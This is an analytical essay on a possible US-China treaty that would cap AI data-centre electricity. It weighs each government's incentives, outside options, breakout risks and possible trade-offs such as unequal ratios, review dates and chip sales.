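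In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centers abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. But according to Hsiao (2026) in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, Amodei also wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation, and conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

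President Trump rejected the idea the next day, during a trip to Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." Superville and Tang (2026) noted in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that Trump accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics. Congress was divided too. Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that neither major safety legislation nor global cooperation was likely before a serious incident.

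On September 14, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) also reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. That weekend, Xi Jinping was in New Delhi, offering developing countries a Chinese-led network for open-source AI.

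In the remarks that reporters quoted, Chinese officials objected to being contained but did not say whether they opposed slowing down itself. This suggests that Beijing would object on the same grounds to a power cap that came with tighter chip controls, but the evidence is thin because a spokesperson answering one question at a press conference is not setting out a negotiating position.

### The Washington and Shenzhen summits

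Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments published matching accounts of their agreement on AI, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both include a channel for reporting incidents.

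Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who think the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. A treaty would need such a group to work out its technical terms.

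The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. It also reports that Washington had tightened limits on AI chip exports just before the meeting. BigGo is a minor financial site, so its account deserves caution.

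China's account is more modest. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account doesn't mention guardrails, chips, computing or power. The understanding that humans should take part in military decisions comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on CNBC, according to AsiaOne. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left open.

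#### The threatened tax on overseas sites

On November 20, back in Washington, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries, "because China will take all of them". He named a planned site in Finland that the administration would not allow. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he gave no rate or date and had not yet told his own officials.

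If the tax became policy, companies that could no longer build in the Gulf or Scandinavia would need still more electricity at home, worsening the American power shortage. Under a cap that counts sites by location, the tax would also discourage companies from moving capacity abroad to escape the limit, which Chinese negotiators should welcome. The loss to American companies may be modest, because data rules and copyright lawsuits already make it hard to train large models overseas, according to Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers*.

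### The electricity gap as a reason to build

Chinese state media present cheap power as an answer to American chip controls. *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng, 2026), a China Daily article, describes a widening "electron gap" that Beijing is turning into a "strategic counterweight". Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, told the newspaper that cheap electricity could be a workaround for the chip sanctions. The chairman of State Grid, the main grid company, wants investment to run "moderately ahead of demand". The article puts planned grid investment at 5 trillion yuan (about $730 billion) over five years.

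The article includes a Washington Post calculation that Chinese data centers pay about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a third of the American price. That discount is much larger than Bank of America's 30 percent. For one megawatt running all year, the lower price would save about $525,000. At the rough chip prices used earlier, that is roughly 9 percent of the yearly cost of the chips. A Chinese company could spend the saving on more chips if more were available to buy.

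Beijing Review's *The Race to Power AI* (2026), an opinion article in a state magazine, argues that even the most advanced chips are useless without reliable power. It also says that a data center in western China costs 50 to 70 percent as much to build and run as one in the east. Both claims may be right, but the cheaper western data centers would still be useless without chips.

American companies use the same gap to ask for faster construction. OpenAI cited an "electron gap" in October 2025 when it urged the White House to help the country build 100 GW of new generating capacity a year. Brookings finds that the Biden and second Trump administrations both treated energy as part of the competition over AI, and that Beijing at first linked the two less openly than Washington did. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) lists "abundant and cheap energy" among the strengths of Chinese AI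 labs but concludes that they lack the chips and money to compete. This conclusion fits the evidence on Chinese chip supply better than the electron-gap argument does, though Anthropic also gains commercially if its Chinese rivals can't get chips.

These claims could mislead negotiators. Until about 2029, cheap power can't make up for China's shortage of chips. A Chinese official who believed otherwise would refuse a cap, and an American official who believed otherwise would want one urgently.

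### The case in Washington

Washington would have reason to prefer a cap in megawatts, because more efficient chips would keep the United States ahead under any equal power cap. A limit on the number of chips would preserve less of that advantage, and a limit on total computing would preserve none of it.

Power is also scarce in the United States, so grid delays might prevent some of the growth that a cap would rule out, though the shortage should ease by 2030. A cap might even be popular. Voters showed considerable hostility to data centers in November's midterm elections, according to *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey, 2026). The LessWrong post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly.

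The third reason is that a cap agreed now would limit China's later growth. If the memory supply grows fast, China could run 80 GW by the end of 2030.

An equal cap that binds both countries would leave the United States with only its advantage in efficiency. The cap would increase the US lead only if China would otherwise use more power for AI than the United States, which on the central estimates won't happen before 2031. A US government that cared only about its lead would have little reason to sign before then.

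The United States has reason to oppose a cap because it would lose both existing capacity and planned growth. Cutting its AI power from 35 to 20 GW would idle 15 GW of sites that cost roughly $400 billion to build and equip, at Epoch AI's price for Colossus 2. Anthropic argues in its paper that more computing lets a lab run more experiments and find better algorithms, so an advantage in chips compounds. It wants tighter export controls to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and thinks safety talks with China go best when that lead is large. An equal cap would make the race closer, and Anthropic warns that labs in a close race would release models with fewer precautions.

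Much of this disagreement is about timing. The United States would lose most, relative to China, in the first two or three years of an equal cap, and would gain from limiting China only after about 2029. Anthropic expects AI powerful enough to transform the economy to arrive by 2028. If that is right, a limit on Chinese growth in 2030 would come too late to affect which country builds it first. People who fear losing control of AI would see the same date as a reason for a cap, since they most want everyone to slow down in the early years.

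### The case in Beijing

In its first years, an equal cap would benefit Beijing and require it to give up very little. China would be allowed 20 GW but would have only enough chips to use 10 GW, then 18 GW, while American companies would have to shut down sites or cancel planned ones. The American lead in computing at the end of 2028 would be 2.8 to 1 instead of 8.3 to 1. China would have to accept inspectors, which is a real concession for a government that publishes little about its AI sites.

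An equal cap would also suit the way Xi talks about the US-China relationship. According to Xinhua, he describes it as based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". In those terms, the same number of megawatts for both countries is easier to defend than a proportional cap, which would give the United States 3.5 times as much as China. Trump's publicly stated wish to stay ahead fits a proportional cap or a freeze better.

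Beijing's main objection would be that a cap takes away China's only way to make up for weak chips, which is to run more of them. A cap wouldn't have this effect for years, because China doesn't yet have enough chips, but a treaty meant to last would have to cover the period when it does.

Measuring the cap in power would also favor foreign chips, which do more computing per watt. At current efficiency, 20 GW of Chinese sites would provide about 6.8 million H100-equivalents. Filling the same allowance with Nvidia H200s would provide 11.4 million, and Nvidia's 2026 chips would provide 26 million. American export officials would therefore have a large say in how much computing China got from its allowance. The cap would also penalize companies that bought from Huawei, even though Beijing wants them to depend less on American suppliers. Huawei and SMIC would have more reason to make efficient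 chips, but they can't do that quickly without advanced chipmaking machines.

### What each side gets without a deal

In bargaining theory, a party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail. A government should reject any deal that leaves it worse off than that, and a government with a good outside option can demand more. Japan agreed in 1922 to limit its battleship tonnage to 60 percent of America's, partly because its outside option was a naval building race against a richer country.

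Slowing down alone is unattractive to both countries. josefely uses game theory to explain why a unilateral slowdown doesn't work, and Trump made much the same point in Ireland. Without a deal, the realistic option for both is to keep building.

A simple model shows how far each government has to fear AI before a deal beats its outside option. Suppose an official counts each unit of the country's own computing as a gain of 1 and each unit of the rival's as a loss of 1. The official also thinks that every unit, wherever it is, adds a shared danger d, such as the risk of losing control. If a cap removes L<sub>own</sub> and L<sub>rival</sub>, the official should accept when:

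$$L_{\text{rival}} + d\,(L_{\text{own}} + L_{\text{rival}}) > L_{\text{own}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d > \frac{L_{\text{own}} - L_{\text{rival}}}{L_{\text{own}} + L_{\text{rival}}}$$

The table gives the lowest d at which an American official would accept, using the earlier central estimates of computing lost in each year.

| Year | Equal cap of 20 GW | Freeze at end-2026 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
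| 2030, slow memory growth in China | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 2030, fast memory growth in China | 0.54 | 0.40 |

A value of 1.00 means the official must think each additional unit of computing does as much shared harm as it does good for its owner. Few American officials have said anything close to that. China loses less computing than the United States in every case, so the threshold for a Chinese official with the same attitude to the rival's computing is below zero. That official would gain from a deal even with no fear of AI.

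The model is crude because it treats the last million chips as equal in value to the first, when a country probably gains less from each addition, and it ignores inspections, prestige and the chance of cheating. Still, it shows which way each government's position moves. Growth in Chinese chip output leaves the United States worse off without a deal and makes Washington more willing to sign. Growth in American power supply does the opposite. In the fast case for 2030, the American threshold for the equal cap is 0.35 if the United States could run only 70 GW without a deal, and 0.70 if it could run 155 GW.

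Washington could probably get its best terms now, while China has few chips and poor alternatives to a deal. Beijing might even accept a freeze. But now is also when Washington has the least reason to want a deal. If it waits until Chinese chip output alarms it, Beijing will be using much more power for AI and will ask for a higher cap.

Each government can also exaggerate how well it would do without a deal. Trump says the United States is ten years ahead of China in chipmaking, according to Rainey, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is three to four years behind. Chinese state media describe a power surplus that can offset sanctions. Such claims can be useful even if the other side's analysts don't believe them, because each government is also telling people at home that it doesn't need a deal. China can bluff somewhat more easily, because outsiders know less about its memory factories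 than about American turbine orders.

### If the treaty collapses

Breakout is a rapid expansion by one party after it leaves or breaks an agreement. How fast each country could expand depends on the chips, buildings and grid connections it has kept in reserve.

Suppose an equal cap of 20 GW starts at the end of 2026 and collapses two years later. China would have spare electricity but no idle chips, because all 18 GW of its chips would already be running under the cap. It could expand only as fast as new chips arrived, about 4 GW a year. The United States would have switched off 15 GW of sites. If their owners kept the chips and the grid connections, they could turn most of them back on within weeks, and the American lead would jump from 2.8:1 to nearly 5:1. A Chinese negotiator would anticipate this and demand that companies remove the chips or dismantle the sites.

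American companies might lose their grid connections even without such a clause. If utilities gave the freed capacity to factories and homes, the AI sites would have to queue for a connection again. Reassigning the power would make the American promise more credible and probably please voters, but it would also leave the United States with large stocks of chips that it had nowhere to run.

By the end of 2030, the danger could come from China. If memory production grows quickly, Chinese factories might have made enough chips to use 80 GW, while the treaty would allow China to run only 20 GW. The other 60 GW of chips would be in storage, and China's grid might have 120 GW to spare. The first building at Huawei's Horinger campus took 20 months from land clearing to operation. If China could build enough data halls in two years, it would run 80 GW, while the United States, adding 20 GW a year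 to its allowance, would run 60 GW. The American lead in computing power would then be about 1.9 to 1, down from 2.5 to 1 under the cap.

For that scenario to happen, China would have to build 30 GW a year, twice what American sites added in 2026, and somebody would have to pay for chips that sit unused. Stored chips also lose value quickly. If hardware gets 40 percent more efficient each year, new chips after three years will do about 2.7 times as much work per watt as the stored ones. A company wouldn't buy chips to leave them unused, but a government preparing for breakout might, and a cap measured only at the electricity meter wouldn't reveal the purchases. The MIRI draft's chip-tracking system would detect them, which is a reason to combine chip tracking with a power cap.

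### What the two sides could trade

#### Unequal ratios

An equal cap is only one option. Allowances proportional to today's fleets would give the United States 3.5 times as many megawatts as China. Allowances that gave each country the same amount of computing would give China 2.5 times as many megawatts as the United States. The geometric mean of these two ratios is about 1.2 to 1 in favor of the United States, so equal megawatts are close to a compromise between two principles that each side could defend.

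Washington might still insist on a larger allowance than China's. If the United States were allowed 30 GW and China 18 GW, China would lose nothing in 2028 on the central estimate, and the American lead that year would be 4.2 to 1, compared with 2.8 to 1 under an equal cap. But 30 to 18 is the same 10:6 ratio that the Washington Naval Treaty imposed on Japan. Beijing would be formally accepting second place in return for an American reduction that it could have had under an equal cap.

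#### Review dates

A short treaty would suit Beijing. If an equal cap of 20 GW ran only to the end of 2028, China could leave just before the cap began to affect it. Washington would want the treaty to last well into the 2030s, or at least to include a penalty for leaving early. The two governments have experience with temporary arrangements. At Shenzhen they agreed to continue a trade truce that was due to expire in January, according to BigGo Finance.

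A compromise would be a long treaty with a review in about 2029, when the limit starts to constrain China. By then, both sides would know far more about Chinese memory output and American power supply. The objection is that each side would stockpile chips and build empty data halls before the review to support its claim to a larger allowance.

#### Adjusting for efficiency

To offset better chips, the parties could lower the cap on a schedule. If they assumed that efficiency rises 40 percent a year, they would divide the cap by 1.4 each year:

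$$20 \text{ GW} \;\rightarrow\; 14.3 \text{ GW} \;\rightarrow\; 10.2 \text{ GW}$$

A country whose whole fleet improved at that rate would keep the same amount of computing power. American companies might come close if they replaced their machines often enough. If Chinese chips didn't improve at all, China's allowance after two years would provide only 3.5 million H100-equivalents, and the American lead would be about 4.9 to 1. Beijing would reject that unless it got its own, slower schedule. Negotiators would then have to agree on how fast each country's chips were improving, which would reopen the argument over chip equivalence that a cap in megawatts was supposed to avoid.

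#### Chips in return for a cap

Washington could also offer China AI chips, which it lacks. Three million Nvidia H200s would give China about a third more computing in 2028 under a 20 GW cap. In return, China might accept closer inspections or a longer term. Trump has said China would get access only to older technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026), and the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips.

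But if the treaty collapsed, China would keep the chips and have plenty of electricity to run them. Amodei and Anthropic oppose such sales altogether, and Washington was tightening its controls in November.

Renting would be easier to reverse, because American companies could serve Chinese customers from sites that count toward the American allowance and cut them off if China broke the agreement. The offer would be worth less to Beijing as a result, since Chinese companies would depend on computers that Washington could switch off. American companies would also have to give up some of their scarce megawatts to serve Chinese customers.
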